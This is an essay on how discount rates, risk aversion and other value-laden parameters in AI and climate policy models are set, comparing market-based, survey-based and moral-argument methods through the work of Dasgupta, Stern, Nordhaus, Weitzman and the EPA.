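# Should one method set every value judgment in AI policy analysis? Discount rates, risk tolerances and where their numbers come from

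## The value judgments inside a policy model and three ways to put numbers on them

To turn forecasts into advice, a policy model also needs numbers that express value judgments. As a crude example, suppose we must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI system now or hold it back. Without the system, everyone alive has exactly 40 more years to live. If the system works, the medicine it makes possible gives everyone 100 years instead. If it fails, it kills everyone at once. How high a chance of failure is worth accepting?

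Simply adding up years of life gives an answer of 60%, since a 40% chance of 100 years averages 40 years. An analyst who counts each year of life 3% less than the year before it will stop at about 27%, because the extra years all come late and so count for little. An analyst who doesn't discount but dislikes gambling with years of life, and values a lifespan by its square root, will stop at about 37%. These analysts agree on every fact in the example, so a better forecast would not settle their disagreement. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) also makes the timing of a launch depend on risk tolerance and a discount rate on future life years.

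A normative parameter is a number in a policy model that expresses a value judgment rather than a fact or forecast. Normative parameters are usually part of a social welfare function, the formula that ranks outcomes for a whole society based on how its members fare. Five of these parameters matter most here.

Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later. Dasgupta (2008) points out in *Discounting climate change* that even a rate of 2% a year gives the wellbeing of people 35 years from now half the weight of our own.

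The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as a person gets richer. At η = 1 an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and at η = 2 a quarter as much. Dasgupta compares two people, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. At η = 2, a 1% loss to the poorer person weighs as much as a 50% loss to the richer one, and at η = 3 as much as a 93% loss.

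Risk aversion, γ, measures how much less an evaluator values a gamble than getting its average outcome for certain. With γ = 2 over consumption, an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 a year is worth the same as a certain $66,667, which is less than the $75,000 average. The square-root rule in the deployment example amounts to γ = 0.5 over years of life. The same person can have a different γ for each kind of gamble.

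Inequality aversion is how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. The standard climate models also use η for this, and Dasgupta treats it as a measure of society's aversion to both inequality and risk in consumption. Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that some philosophers, called prioritarians, would go further and give more weight to gains in wellbeing itself, not only in consumption, when they go to someone badly off. Greaves also notes that the standard framework treats everyone alive at a given date as having the same consumption, so it leaves out inequality within a generation.

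The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, the figure is $5 million. An analyst has to decide whose payments to use. In 1996 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, found no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. Almost all the studies it reviewed put a lower value on lives in poor countries. According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, using the rich-country value everywhere would make the estimated damage from climate change several times larger.

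### The Ramsey rule

Two of these parameters combine with a forecast to give the discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which the weight of a unit of future consumption falls. The derivation starts from the usual social welfare function, which adds up the wellbeing U that each generation gets from its consumption C and discounts it at the rate ρ:

W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1 + ρ) + U(C₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

Now take one unit of consumption away from this year and ask how much extra consumption next year would leave W unchanged. With a constant η, an extra unit of consumption adds wellbeing in proportion to C^(−η). The unit lost this year therefore costs C₀^(−η), and a unit gained next year is worth C₁^(−η)/(1 + ρ). If consumption grows at the rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, and it takes (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η units next year to replace one unit now. That amount is what 1 + r means, so

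1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η, or, when the rates are small, r = ρ + ηg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who studied optimal saving in 1928. Under the rule, future consumption counts for less partly because it comes later (ρ) and partly because it goes to people who will be richer (ηg). The second effect reverses if people will be poorer. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, for example, ρ = 0 and η = 2 give a discount rate of −2%, so a unit of consumption in the future counts for more than a unit now.

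The discount rate r therefore combines two value judgments with a forecast of growth. People who make the same value judgments can still disagree about r if they expect different growth, and people who differ on both judgments can arrive at the same r.

Dasgupta applies the rule to the preferred parameters of three economists who reached very different conclusions about climate policy. William Cline, in 1992, and Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review for the British government, both urged strong and immediate action. William Nordhaus, in 1994, recommended carbon controls that start low and tighten over decades. All three expected the world to keep getting richer. With the Stern review's growth forecast of 1.3% a year, the rule gives the following results.

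| | ρ | η | r | Value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 1.95% | $145 |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.30% | $15 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.40% | $249 |

(Dasgupta prints 2.05% for Cline, which seems to be a slip: 1.5 × 1.3% is 1.95%. Nothing in the argument turns on it.)

The last column shows why a gap of about three percentage points matters. Over a century, Nordhaus's 4.3% a year compounds to a factor of about 67 and Stern's 1.4% to a factor of about 4, so the present value of a loss 100 years away is about 17 times smaller at Nordhaus's rate. Both use the same η, so the gap between their rates comes entirely from ρ. Dasgupta concludes that ρ, more than any new climate science, explains why Cline and Stern wanted to spend heavily at once and Nordhaus did not.

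### Three elicitation methods

An elicitation method is a way of putting a number on a normative parameter. An analyst can set the number by looking at what people choose, asking them what they prefer, or arguing about what is right.

Nordhaus relies on what economists call revealed preference, which is what people value as inferred from what they choose, for example in markets. As Kelleher (2017) describes in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, Nordhaus sets r equal to the return that investors can actually get, then works backwards to values of ρ and η that would produce it. But this is one equation with two unknowns. If the market return were 4.3% and growth 1.3%, then η = 1 would imply ρ = 3%, η = 2 would imply 1.7%, and η = 3 would imply 0.4%, which is not far from Stern's figure. All three pairs fit the market return, so the analyst needs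 further evidence about behaviour to settle η.

Stated preference is what people say they would choose or approve of in a survey or experiment. The best-known survey on discounting, published by the economist Martin Weitzman in 2001, is a slightly awkward example because it asked about r, which combines a growth forecast with the respondent's values. Weitzman asked about 2,800 economists for their best estimate of the right real discount rate for environmental projects over a long horizon, and 2,160 of them from 49 countries replied. Each gave a single number, from which the forecast and the values cannot be separated. Dasgupta did not answer, on the grounds that a single constant rate presupposes constant growth over 300 years or more. Some respondents may also have based their numbers on interest rates and others on their own moral judgment, in which case a survey of experts combines the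 other two methods.

Stern's treatment of ρ is an example of moral argument. Ramsey had already called discounting future wellbeing "ethically indefensible", but as Dasgupta remarks, this states a belief without arguing for it. Stern argues from impartiality that a future generation, if it will be present, has the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one, so impatience is no reason to discount its wellbeing. The remaining 0.1% in Stern's ρ is the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct and that generation never exists. This 0.1% is a forecast, although ρ is a normative parameter.

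The two sides in this debate are usually called prescriptive and descriptive, names that date from 1996. Kelleher and Wagner (2018), in *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics*, trace them to a chapter that Kenneth Arrow and five co-authors, including Cline, wrote for the IPCC's Second Assessment Report. The chapter distinguished a prescriptive approach, based on the discount rates people should apply, from a descriptive approach, based on the rates they do apply when they save and invest. Arrow later wrote that the co-authors' discussions had been clarifying, "if only by way of disagreement". The report's summary gave a range of 0.5% to 3% for rates built up from time preference and rising incomes, and 3% to 6% for rates taken from market returns. At a rate of 1%, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $370 today, and at 5% it is worth $7.60.

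A descriptivist would set parameters from observed behaviour, and a prescriptivist would set them by moral argument. Kelleher thinks the labels are imperfect because people on both sides recommend policies, so descriptivists do more than describe. The labels also have no obvious place for surveys, and they encourage people to classify whole analyses when the choice of method comes up separately for each parameter. Kelleher and Wagner's definition allows for this, since someone can be a prescriptivist about ρ and not about η.

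### What consistency could mean

That possibility raises the question of whether an analyst should always use the same method for every normative parameter in one analysis (uniform elicitation), or whether using different methods for different parameters (mixed elicitation) is sometimes acceptable or even better. An analyst using mixed elicitation might, for example, set ρ by moral argument and η from market behaviour.

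Most of the argument about how to choose these parameters comes from climate economics, and very little of it was written with AI in mind. Climate policy has costs now and benefits a century or more away, so economists could not ignore the choice. Models of AI deployment use many of the same parameters.

Dasgupta argues against mixing methods. He considers Nordhaus at least consistent, because Nordhaus relied only on revealed preference. Cline and Stern took η from studies of consumer behaviour but ρ from moral philosophers. Dasgupta calls this "neither good economics nor good philosophy", though defenders of mixing disagree.

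"Consistent" can have two easily confused meanings here. It can mean that the values cohere, so that one person could hold all of them at once and accept what they jointly imply, or that they share a source. An analysis can be consistent in either sense without being consistent in the other.

Another of Dasgupta's criticisms of Stern shows that a coherence test can ignore where the numbers came from. Imagine a simple economy in which capital earns a fixed return i. The best share of output to save is then roughly (i − ρ)/(ηi). With a return of 4% and Stern's values of ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, the present generation should save about 97% of its output for descendants who will be vastly richer. Few people who accept the two values would accept that saving rate. Raising η to 2 lowers it to 49%, and raising η to 3 lowers it to 32%. Stern objected that the model is very artificial. Dasgupta agrees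 but replies that the big climate models hide which parameter drives the result. Whoever is right, the test would give the same 97% whether a philosopher had argued for Stern's two values or an econometrician had estimated them from household data.

Taking every value from the same kind of source doesn't guarantee that the values will be consistent. Observed choices alone have produced several values of η. In 1976 Stern inferred η = 2 from British income tax rates, and thirty years later the Stern review cited consumer behaviour for η = 1. Dasgupta cites an estimate of between 2 and 4 from American consumers. The small sums that rich countries spend on foreign aid suggest much less concern for the poor than η = 3 would require. If an analyst sets the weight on today's poor from aid budgets and the weight on future generations from income taxes, every number comes from observed choices, but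 the analysis contains two different answers to how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person. Dasgupta offers reasons for treating the two groups differently, chiefly that rich countries bear more responsibility for climate change than for poverty abroad, but these are moral reasons that no amount of data on aid and taxes could supply.

An analyst can check a set of numbers for coherence directly, wherever they came from, so the risk of incoherent values doesn't by itself justify using one elicitation method for every parameter. Anyone who wants a single method needs another reason to care where the numbers come from.

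## The case for taking every parameter from observed choices

Descriptivists also care about who chooses the values. A century of moral argument about ρ has not produced agreement, so a government that relies on moral argument has to choose whose to follow. Nordhaus made this complaint in a 2007 response to the Stern review, quoted by Kelleher and Wagner. He wrote that Stern had taken "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and was practising "Government House utilitarianism", a phrase that evokes a colonial governor deciding what is best for the governed. The complaint applies even if Stern's arguments are good, because people who save and invest as though they disagree with him have not accepted those arguments, and descriptivists think public policy should follow the values people act on.

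Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argues that economists, as professionals, should distinguish their own preference for apples over oranges from other people's. Weitzman thinks Cline and Stern failed to make this kind of distinction when they set ρ at or near zero on "philosopher-king" grounds, without trying to work out what rate more representative people reveal in their behaviour. Weitzman admits that this rate is hard to infer, especially for decisions about the next century, but argues that even a good-faith attempt might help convince the public that economists are not just imposing their own values on everyone else.

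Choosing the parameters more or less decides the policy, and descriptivists don't think the analyst should make that decision. Suppose that spending 1% of GDP now would prevent a loss of 5% of GDP a century from now. Weitzman calculates that with Stern's parameters the benefits are 4.5 times the costs. With ρ = 2%, η = 2 and growth of 2%, which Weitzman guesses most economists would find reasonable, the benefits are only about a tenth of the costs.

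Market rates can also be defended without any claim about people's values. Suppose $1,000 spent on cutting emissions today would prevent $20,000 of damage in 100 years. The same $1,000 invested at 4.3% would grow to about $67,000 by then. People alive at that time could pay for the damage and have $47,000 left over, so even someone who cares about them as much as about people alive today should invest the money instead. Stern's 1.4% would favour the emissions project, because at that rate the damage has a present value of about $5,000. Economists call the return that the project gives up the opportunity cost of capital.

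This argument works only if somebody invests the $1,000 and leaves it alone for a century. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which relies on market rates, concedes in its 2023 report on the social cost of greenhouse gases that nobody can guarantee this, though each generation hands on knowledge, infrastructure and other capital. In *Discounting the Distant Future*, Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023) reply that compensation is little use to people who never receive it. Weitzman also argues that sea walls and air conditioners can make up for mild warming, but that it is hard to imagine an investment that would make up for mass extinctions.

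Opportunity cost also supports a value for r only, and doesn't tell an analyst how to split it into ρ and η.

### Fitting ρ and η together

Pairs of values for ρ and η that fit the same market return give different discount rates when growth changes. Two of Weitzman's examples, ρ = 2% with η = 2 and ρ = 0% with η = 3, both give a discount rate of 6% when growth is 2%. The table shows the rate each pair gives at other growth rates, and the value today of a $1,000 loss in 100 years.

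| Growth | r if ρ = 2%, η = 2 | Value today | r if ρ = 0%, η = 3 | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 10% | $0.07 | 12% | $0.01 |
| 2% | 6% | $2.95 | 6% | $2.95 |
| 1% | 4% | $19.80 | 3% | $52 |
| 0% | 2% | $138 | 0% | $1,000 |

If growth stops, an analyst using the pair with no pure time preference will spend seven times as much to prevent the same loss as an analyst using the other pair. If growth doubles, the first analyst will spend less than the second. An analyst also can't take ρ from one pair and η from the other. With growth of 2%, ρ = 2% and η = 3 give a rate of 8%, which doesn't match the return that both pairs fit. This can easily happen when ρ and η come from separate studies of behaviour, so a descriptivist has to estimate them jointly.

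When uncertainty about growth makes the right discount rate uncertain, the analyst should average the present values, not the rates. In Weitzman's example, the right rate over a century is equally likely to be 6% or 1.4%. The effective rate is then about 2%, well below the 3.7% midpoint, because nearly all of the expected present value comes from the low-rate case.

Suppose growth will turn out to be either 1% or 3% a year permanently, with equal chances. Both pairs still give an effective rate close to 6% for the coming year. Over a century, the effective rate drops to 4.7% with η = 2 and to 3.7% with η = 3, because a higher η widens the gap between the possible rates. The level of interest rates today therefore gives one equation in ρ and η, and the speed at which effective rates fall with the time horizon gives a second, which is enough to solve for both.

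### The EPA's calibration

Newell, Pizer and Prest apply this idea to discounting in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon* (2022). They call their method descriptive because it matches both observed short-term interest rates and the modelled behaviour of long-term ones. Rennert and colleagues (2021), a group that included all three economists, calibrated the discounting parameters to fit probabilistic projections of economic growth. The EPA adopted the approach in 2023 to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

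The agency started from the inflation-adjusted return on ten-year US Treasury securities. From 1991 to 2020 this averaged between 1.55% and 1.98%, depending on the measure of expected inflation, and from 1973 to 2020 it averaged between 2.12% and 2.80%. The EPA settled on three target rates to cover this range. For each target it then looked for the ρ and η that meet two conditions. The effective rate has to average the target over the first ten years, and its later decline has to match estimates of interest-rate uncertainty by the economists Michael Bauer and Glenn Rudebusch. The EPA's report gives these results:

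| | Target of 1.5% | Target of 2% | Target of 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.46% |
| η | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.42 |

In each run of the model, ρ and η stay fixed while the discount rate r changes with growth, so the same damage counts for more in a future where people are poor than in one where they are rich. A constant rate would miss this difference. In slides for Vermont's climate council, the EPA (2024) put its central estimate of the social cost of carbon at $190 a ton for emissions in 2020, up from $51 in the earlier federal estimate. Discounting accounts for only part of the increase, since the agency also updated its projections of growth, climate and damage.

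The calibrated values are close to those Stern defended on moral grounds. In the 1.5% case, ρ is lower than Stern's 0.1% and η is almost the same. So taking the parameters from markets doesn't have to mean discounting the future heavily, although it did when Nordhaus and Weitzman criticized Stern.

But the agreement depends on bond yields staying low. All three cases use the same growth projections, so ρ and η differ only because the target rates do. The EPA based the highest target on the longer run of data, so starting the data in 1973 instead of 1991 can raise ρ from 0.20% to 0.46%. The EPA cites evidence of a structural break in interest rates during the 1990s. That supports using recent yields to predict interest rates, but it is an odd reason to change one's mind about how much later wellbeing matters.

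The EPA followed an earlier federal working group, which had judged the descriptive approach the most defensible and transparent available. Heal and colleagues have some sympathy with that, because an agency that expects lawsuits would much rather point to data than defend an ethical judgment. But they think using a market rate is still an ethical judgment, because it lets markets decide the ethical question. The EPA acknowledges that its choice has "normative dimensions".

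### Objections to relying on bond yields

One of Heal and colleagues' objections is that active securities markets reach a few decades ahead at most, while the EPA's model runs to 2300. The agency fitted a relationship to ten-year securities and has to assume it holds for almost three centuries. Behavioural studies suggest that people are more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, in which case the extrapolated rates will be too high.

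The best evidence in reply comes from housing. People in Britain and Singapore can own a home permanently or for a very long fixed term, and the economist Stefano Giglio and co-authors used these contracts to infer a discount rate of 2.6% for payoffs 100 years away. They argue that the long-run rate on a safe investment should be no higher, because housing is risky. The EPA's target rates are all below 2.6%. Heal and colleagues answer that such data can only bound the rates for certain risky assets, and that nobody knows how a market would price a safe payoff 100 or 200 years away.

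Missing markets also make preferences harder to infer. If some payoffs have no market, infinitely many accounts of people's preferences fit the existing prices, and no empirical method can determine which is correct. The EPA's calibration produces a single ρ and a single η for each target only because the agency had already assumed that preferences follow the Ramsey formula.

That assumption does badly once the analyst looks at other assets. Weitzman puts the real return on short-term Treasury bills at about 1% and the return on shares at about 7%. If consumption growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², the standard theory gives two formulas:

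safe return = ρ + ηg − ½η²σ²

extra return on shares = ησ²

Weitzman assumes average growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 2%, so σ² is 0.0004. Explaining an extra return of 6 percentage points then requires η = 0.06/0.0004 = 150. Putting that into the first formula, with a safe return of 1%, gives ρ = 151% a year. Nobody thinks these numbers describe anyone's values. Weitzman criticises Stern for ignoring revealed preference, then calls it a "fantasy" that ρ and η should match the observed facts of economic behaviour. Kelleher and Wagner note that by 2012 Weitzman was defending ρ = 0.

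A descriptivist has several possible answers. The EPA can say that it started from a safe rate because its model lets growth and climate damage vary together, so the results already include a premium for risk, and a rate taken from shares would count that risk twice. Weitzman suggests that shares pay so well because investors fear rare disasters that haven't yet shown up in the data, which would explain the gap with ordinary values of ρ and η. Other economists use Epstein-Zin preferences, which give risk and time separate parameters. Any of these might be right, but an analyst who has to choose a theory of asset prices before getting a value for η is no longer taking that value from observed behaviour alone.

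Even if markets existed for every date, people who are not yet alive couldn't trade in them, so market prices would leave out the group with the most at stake. A descriptivist can reply that democratic governments answer to people alive now, and that future generations count to the extent that those people care about them. Heal and colleagues think governments also have a duty to look after citizens who haven't been born.

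Market behaviour is also a questionable guide to the values of some people who do trade. The EPA points out that many households borrow on credit cards or from payday lenders at very high rates. This may reflect how they weigh the present against the future, but it may also reflect poverty or a poor understanding of the loan. Bond yields don't show which explanation is right, and anyone who excludes such borrowing from the evidence has to explain why.

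As an alternative, Heal and colleagues would use methods from voting theory to combine experts' ethical views, taken from existing surveys. One such method selects the median opinion about ρ, which was 0.5% in the survey they cite. That is higher than all three of the EPA's values, so in this instance replacing market data with ethical opinion would have raised the rate of pure time preference. Other ways of combining the same opinions give lower values.

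### Impatience or partiality

Suppose analysts solved all of these problems and knew exactly how much people would give up for later generations. Greene (2024) argues in *Social bias, not time bias* that this still wouldn't be evidence of pure time preference.

People seem to prefer having good things sooner mainly when the pleasures and pains are their own and they have to sit through the wait. Greene asks the reader to choose between one cookie now and two cookies in ten hours. Ten hours is a long wait, but it would hardly matter if you were about to spend those hours unconscious in a stasis chamber. In experiments, people are much less biased towards the near future, and sometimes not biased at all, when they choose on behalf of someone else. The benefits of climate policy in 2200 will go to other people, and those choosing the policy now will be dead for most of the wait.

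If people care less about distant generations, Greene thinks the more likely explanation is that they feel less connected to them. Greene's example is Cleopatra deciding whether to have an extra dessert that would somehow cause a stranger's death many centuries later. She might well care more about a future queen than a future commoner, but it's hard to believe she would care more about a commoner living in 1522 than one living in 2022. Yet with a ρ of just 1%, the earlier death would count about 145 times as much as the later one.

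Greene's argument still allows descriptivists to rely on behaviour. At a minimum, they could keep their estimates of ρ and relabel them as rough estimates of social preference. More ambitiously, they could measure the effect of social distance directly. Psychologists already do this by asking participants to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, then choose between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given place on the list. The researchers vary the sums until the participant is indifferent.

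A constant ρ keeps shrinking the weight on later generations for as long as the model runs. If people discount later generations because of social distance rather than time, the weight might fall over the first few generations and then level off, because someone born in 300 years is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 200. Greene reports that people discount lives saved in the distant future at a lower rate than lives saved soon, which is easier to explain by social distance than by time. But research on social discounting is still at too early a stage to provide a rate for policy models.

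Bond yields are poor evidence on this question. Heal and colleagues point out that interest rates come from private decisions about people's own consumption, and someone can be impatient about their own life without believing that their great-grandchildren matter less. Greene considers partiality towards people we feel close to easier to defend than a bias towards the near future. Whether a government should share its citizens' partiality is a moral question that more accurate measurement won't answer.

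### The axioms behind the Ramsey rule

Kelleher and Wagner argue that, even with perfect data, an analyst can't estimate ρ and η without first assuming a social welfare function that adds up wellbeing across time. Ramsey simply assumed such a function. Later theorists derived it from axioms, which are general conditions that a ranking of outcomes has to satisfy. Real preferences easily violate the axioms used in the two leading derivations.

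Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 derivation rules out nearly every way in which consumption in one year could affect the value of consumption in another. But people get used to a comfortable life, and a modest income is harder to bear after a high one. John Harsanyi's 1955 derivation requires both individuals and society to rank gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good each outcome would be. Many people break that rule, for example by giving extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

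A descriptivist who uses the Ramsey rule accepts its form on theoretical grounds, despite behavioural evidence against it, yet insists that only behaviour may supply the numbers. This analyst still uses one elicitation method for every parameter, but choosing the formula and choosing the parameters both involve judging which outcomes are better. Kelleher and Wagner ask why, if it is acceptable to argue for the formula from general principles, it is a breach of professional discipline to argue for ρ in the same way.

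The best reply they consider appeals to democracy. One can argue on moral grounds that a society should be a democracy, then let the voters decide what it does. In the same way, an analyst could use moral reasoning to choose the form of the social welfare function and to conclude that its parameters should come from people's behaviour. On this view, combining moral reasoning with observed behaviour is deliberate and has a single justification.

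Replying to Weitzman in 2012, the philosopher John Broome accepts the comparison with democracy but points out that citizens argue about how to vote as well as voting. An economist who argues for ρ = 0 is joining that debate and imposes nothing, since the public is free to reject the argument. Kelleher and Wagner agree, and think economists can legitimately both organise the preferences people already have and work out what moral reasons imply about the preferences they should have.

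Broome's answer seems right, but it fits an economist writing a book better than an agency whose chosen rate goes straight into regulations. Nordhaus's worry about planners has more force for the agency. But the comparison with democracy supports market data less than it might seem to, because people influence market returns in proportion to the money they save or borrow, not equally as voters do. Someone who wants policy to follow the public's values could just as well ask people how much weight future generations should get, which would mean using stated preferences instead of revealed ones.

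## The case for settling every parameter by moral argument

One can try to work out by argument, rather than by asking the public, how much weight future generations should get. Ramsey, Broome and Dasgupta take this approach. They think when people live has no bearing on how much their wellbeing matters. This view still allows discounting money or goods, since, as Broome (1994) points out in *Discounting the future*, one can consistently discount future commodities while refusing to discount future wellbeing.

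Dasgupta develops the approach furthest. On this view, nobody can argue directly for a discount rate of, say, 2%, because the rate depends on a forecast as well as a conception of justice.

Nobody can infer the right discount rate from market returns either. Suppose a $100 investment in a power plant pays its owner $105 a year later, but the plant's emissions do $10 of damage to other people. The owner earns 5%, but society as a whole loses 5%. Dasgupta writes that, for all we know, energy-intensive investments are like this today. The return on capital equals the right discount rate only in an economy that already invests as well as it could, and an economy with a serious climate problem doesn't.

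Dasgupta also answers the opportunity-cost argument, by counting lost investment as a cost of the project and leaving the discount rate alone. Suppose capital earns 4% and people reinvest enough of it for consumption to grow by 1.3% a year. A dollar of capital then provides 2.7 cents of consumption in the first year, and this amount grows by 1.3% a year. With ρ = 0.1% and η = 2, the discount rate is 2.7%, so the whole stream is worth $1.93. At the same rate, preventing $20,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $1,390 today. A $1,000 project that prevents this damage is worthwhile if the money comes out of consumption. If it all comes out of investment, the true cost is $1,930 and the project isn't worthwhile.

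### Testing values by their consequences

Moral argument has to produce numbers, so Dasgupta proposes values for ρ and η, works out what they would require in a simple economy, and revises them if the result is unacceptable. The philosopher John Rawls called the end point of this kind of process a reflective equilibrium. Dasgupta is willing to test the values in economies much simpler than ours because many people think sound value judgments should hold in possible worlds as well as the actual one.

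One way to test a value of η is to compare losses to two people, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. At η = 1, a 1% loss to the poorer person is only as bad as a 1% loss to the richer one. At η = 1.5, it is as bad as a 9% loss to the richer person. At η = 2, it is as bad as a 50% loss, which would leave the richer person with $18,000, and at η = 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss, which would leave $2,520.

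Dasgupta concedes that perhaps not many people would accept even the trade-off at η = 2. Taken at face value, the test counts against the values Dasgupta recommends. But people's reactions to large transfers partly reflect a belief that redistribution weakens incentives to work and invest. Because the test ignores incentives, Dasgupta doubts that intuitions about it are worth much.

Dasgupta prefers the saving test, which gave a rate of about 97% for Stern's values. The formula behind it follows from the Ramsey rule. Wealth K, including skills, knowledge and natural resources, earns the fixed return i, so output is iK a year. The return that would just make it worthwhile to save one more unit is r = ρ + ηg. If i is higher than r, people should save more. Consumption then grows faster, which raises r. If i is lower than r, they should save less. Under the best plan, therefore, r = i, and

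g = (i − ρ)/η.

If people save a share s of output, wealth grows by siK a year, which is a growth rate of si. Consumption is a fixed share of output, so it grows at the same rate and g = si. Putting the two expressions for g together gives

s = (i − ρ)/(ηi).

The table shows the results for i = 4% and ρ = 0.1%. The last two columns give consumption as a percentage of today's output.

| η | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption | Consumption now | Consumption in 100 years |
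| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.5% | 3.9% | 2.5 | 124 |
| 2 | 49% | 1.95% | 51 | 360 |
| 3 | 32.5% | 1.3% | 68 | 248 |

At η = 1 the present generation lives on a fortieth of what it produces. Its children and grandchildren don't do well either, because they have to save just as much. Consumption takes about 155 years to overtake the level it would have reached at η = 2. Everyone alive before then is worse off, for the benefit of people who would otherwise have been about 20 times richer than the first generation.

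In *Accounting for well-being*, a response to the Stern review, Dasgupta bases the range of 2 to 3 for η on a judgment about what one generation can reasonably ask of another. Dasgupta calls the 97.5% saving rate "patently absurd" and contrasts it with a British rate of about 15%, but does not choose η to match British saving, which would take a value of 6.5. Values of 2 and 3 give saving rates of 49% and 32%, which Dasgupta finds "far more palatable" although they are two or three times what Britain was saving.

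*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) takes a different approach to the same difficulty. It sets ρ, the discount rate on future wellbeing, at zero and derives the rule that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between current wellbeing and the highest attainable level, called Bliss. In its example, Bliss is 8 units of wellbeing. A family that spends £200 a year has 3 units, and an extra pound would add about a sixtieth of a unit. The gap is 5 units, so the family should save 5 × 60 = £300 of its £500 income. Ramsey admits that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest, but keeps the rule.

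### Why Dasgupta raises η instead of ρ

A higher ρ would also lower saving. With η = 1 and ρ = 2.05%, the saving rate is 49%, the same as with η = 2 and ρ = 0.1%. Dasgupta therefore needs a reason other than the saving test to prefer the second pair.

Someone who objects to the 97.5% saving rate because it takes from the poor to give to the rich should raise η rather than ρ. A higher ρ gives later people less weight however poor they are, while a higher η gives them less weight only if they are richer than us. Suppose consumption shrinks by 1% a year, so that a $1,000 loss in 100 years falls on people much poorer than we are. With ρ = 0.1% and η = 2, the loss counts as about $6,800 today. With ρ = 2.05% and η = 1, it counts as about $350.

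This is also the best argument for setting both parameters by moral reasoning. The amount people should save depends on ρ and η together, so nobody can tell whether a value of ρ is acceptable without knowing η. Analysts who have fixed ρ by moral argument and η from data have nothing left to adjust if the combination requires something absurd. This makes Dasgupta's complaint about Stern's mixture of methods easier to understand.

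One can be impartial between generations without accepting Stern's conclusions about climate policy. With growth of 1.3%, ρ = 0.1% and η = 3 give a discount rate of 4.0%, close to Nordhaus's 4.3%. The two positions differ when the future is uncertain, because a high η is also a reason to save as a precaution. In Dasgupta's model with η = 3, a sizeable risk to the return on capital raises the best saving rate from about a third to nearly a half.

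With still larger risks, the method fails to give an answer. Once the standard deviation of the yearly return reaches about 17 percentage points, there is no best saving rate at η = 3. Whatever share people save, a higher share would be better, yet at 100% nobody ever consumes anything. Setting η close to 1 would avoid the problem, but Dasgupta rejects this as a technical fix because it would bring back the extreme saving rates. Dasgupta suspects that the problem comes partly from assuming that η is the same at every level of consumption. With ρ near zero, η alone has to represent all of a society's concern about distribution across generations.

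In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Dasgupta is less willing to fix even ρ in advance. If production depends on an exhaustible resource, the best plan with a positive ρ can let consumption fall to zero in the long run, while with ρ = 0 consumption rises indefinitely. But where capital is productive, later generations already have an advantage over earlier ones, and a positive ρ is one way to offset it. Dasgupta now thinks it foolish to treat any ethical principle as sacrosanct before seeing what it implies in a range of plausible economies. This position is more faithful to the method, but it means giving up the claim that impartiality alone settles ρ.

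### Whose moral judgment counts

Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, agrees that moral considerations should set the parameters but doubts that moral theory can set them. Impartiality supports ρ = 0, and a theory that counts only the welfare of the worst-off generation supports an infinite η, but no moral theory supports η = 2 over η = 2.5. Mintz-Woo worries that philosophers will favour special values like zero because they know how to argue for those.

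Dasgupta can reply that the numbers come from judgments about consequences, not from a theory, but those judgments are rough. In one article, Dasgupta suggests ranges for η of 2 to 3, 2 to 4, and 1.5 to 3. With growth of 1.3% and ρ = 0.1%, a $1,000 loss a century from now is worth $131 today at η = 1.5 and $6 at η = 4.

Mintz-Woo would give extra weight to people who have worked with the parameters and know what happens when they change. This makes some sense, since few people have any feel for η, but it would also make a small group of modellers the moral experts, which is roughly what Nordhaus and Weitzman complained about. Dasgupta is uneasy about this too, and warns ethicists against issuing instructions "like a philosopher-king or a Whitehall Mandarin". If a citizen isn't persuaded that ρ should be near zero, Dasgupta thinks their view should count equally and the analyst should also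 try other values of ρ. An analyst who follows this advice will often have to report several answers.

### Partiality as a moral position

Experts who reason carefully may also disagree about ρ. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern considers only impersonal ethics, which gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight. Under agent-relative ethics, people's duties depend partly on their relationships, so they may owe more to their family or country than to strangers. Beckerman and Hepburn trace this tradition to David Hume, who thought our sense of duty follows the natural course of our affections. Stern appeals to our concern for our children and grandchildren, but parents who treat their own children equally don't usually care as much about other people's children.

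Beckerman and Hepburn sketch how this could lead to a positive ρ. People might give the next generation less weight than their own, the one after that less still, and all later generations the same small weight. Suppose the weights are 50%, 25% and then 10% for everyone later, and a generation lasts 35 years. Over the first century, these weights are roughly equivalent to a ρ of 2% a year. Over 350 years the average is only about 0.7%, and it keeps falling. The argument therefore supports a positive ρ, but not the constant one that most models use.

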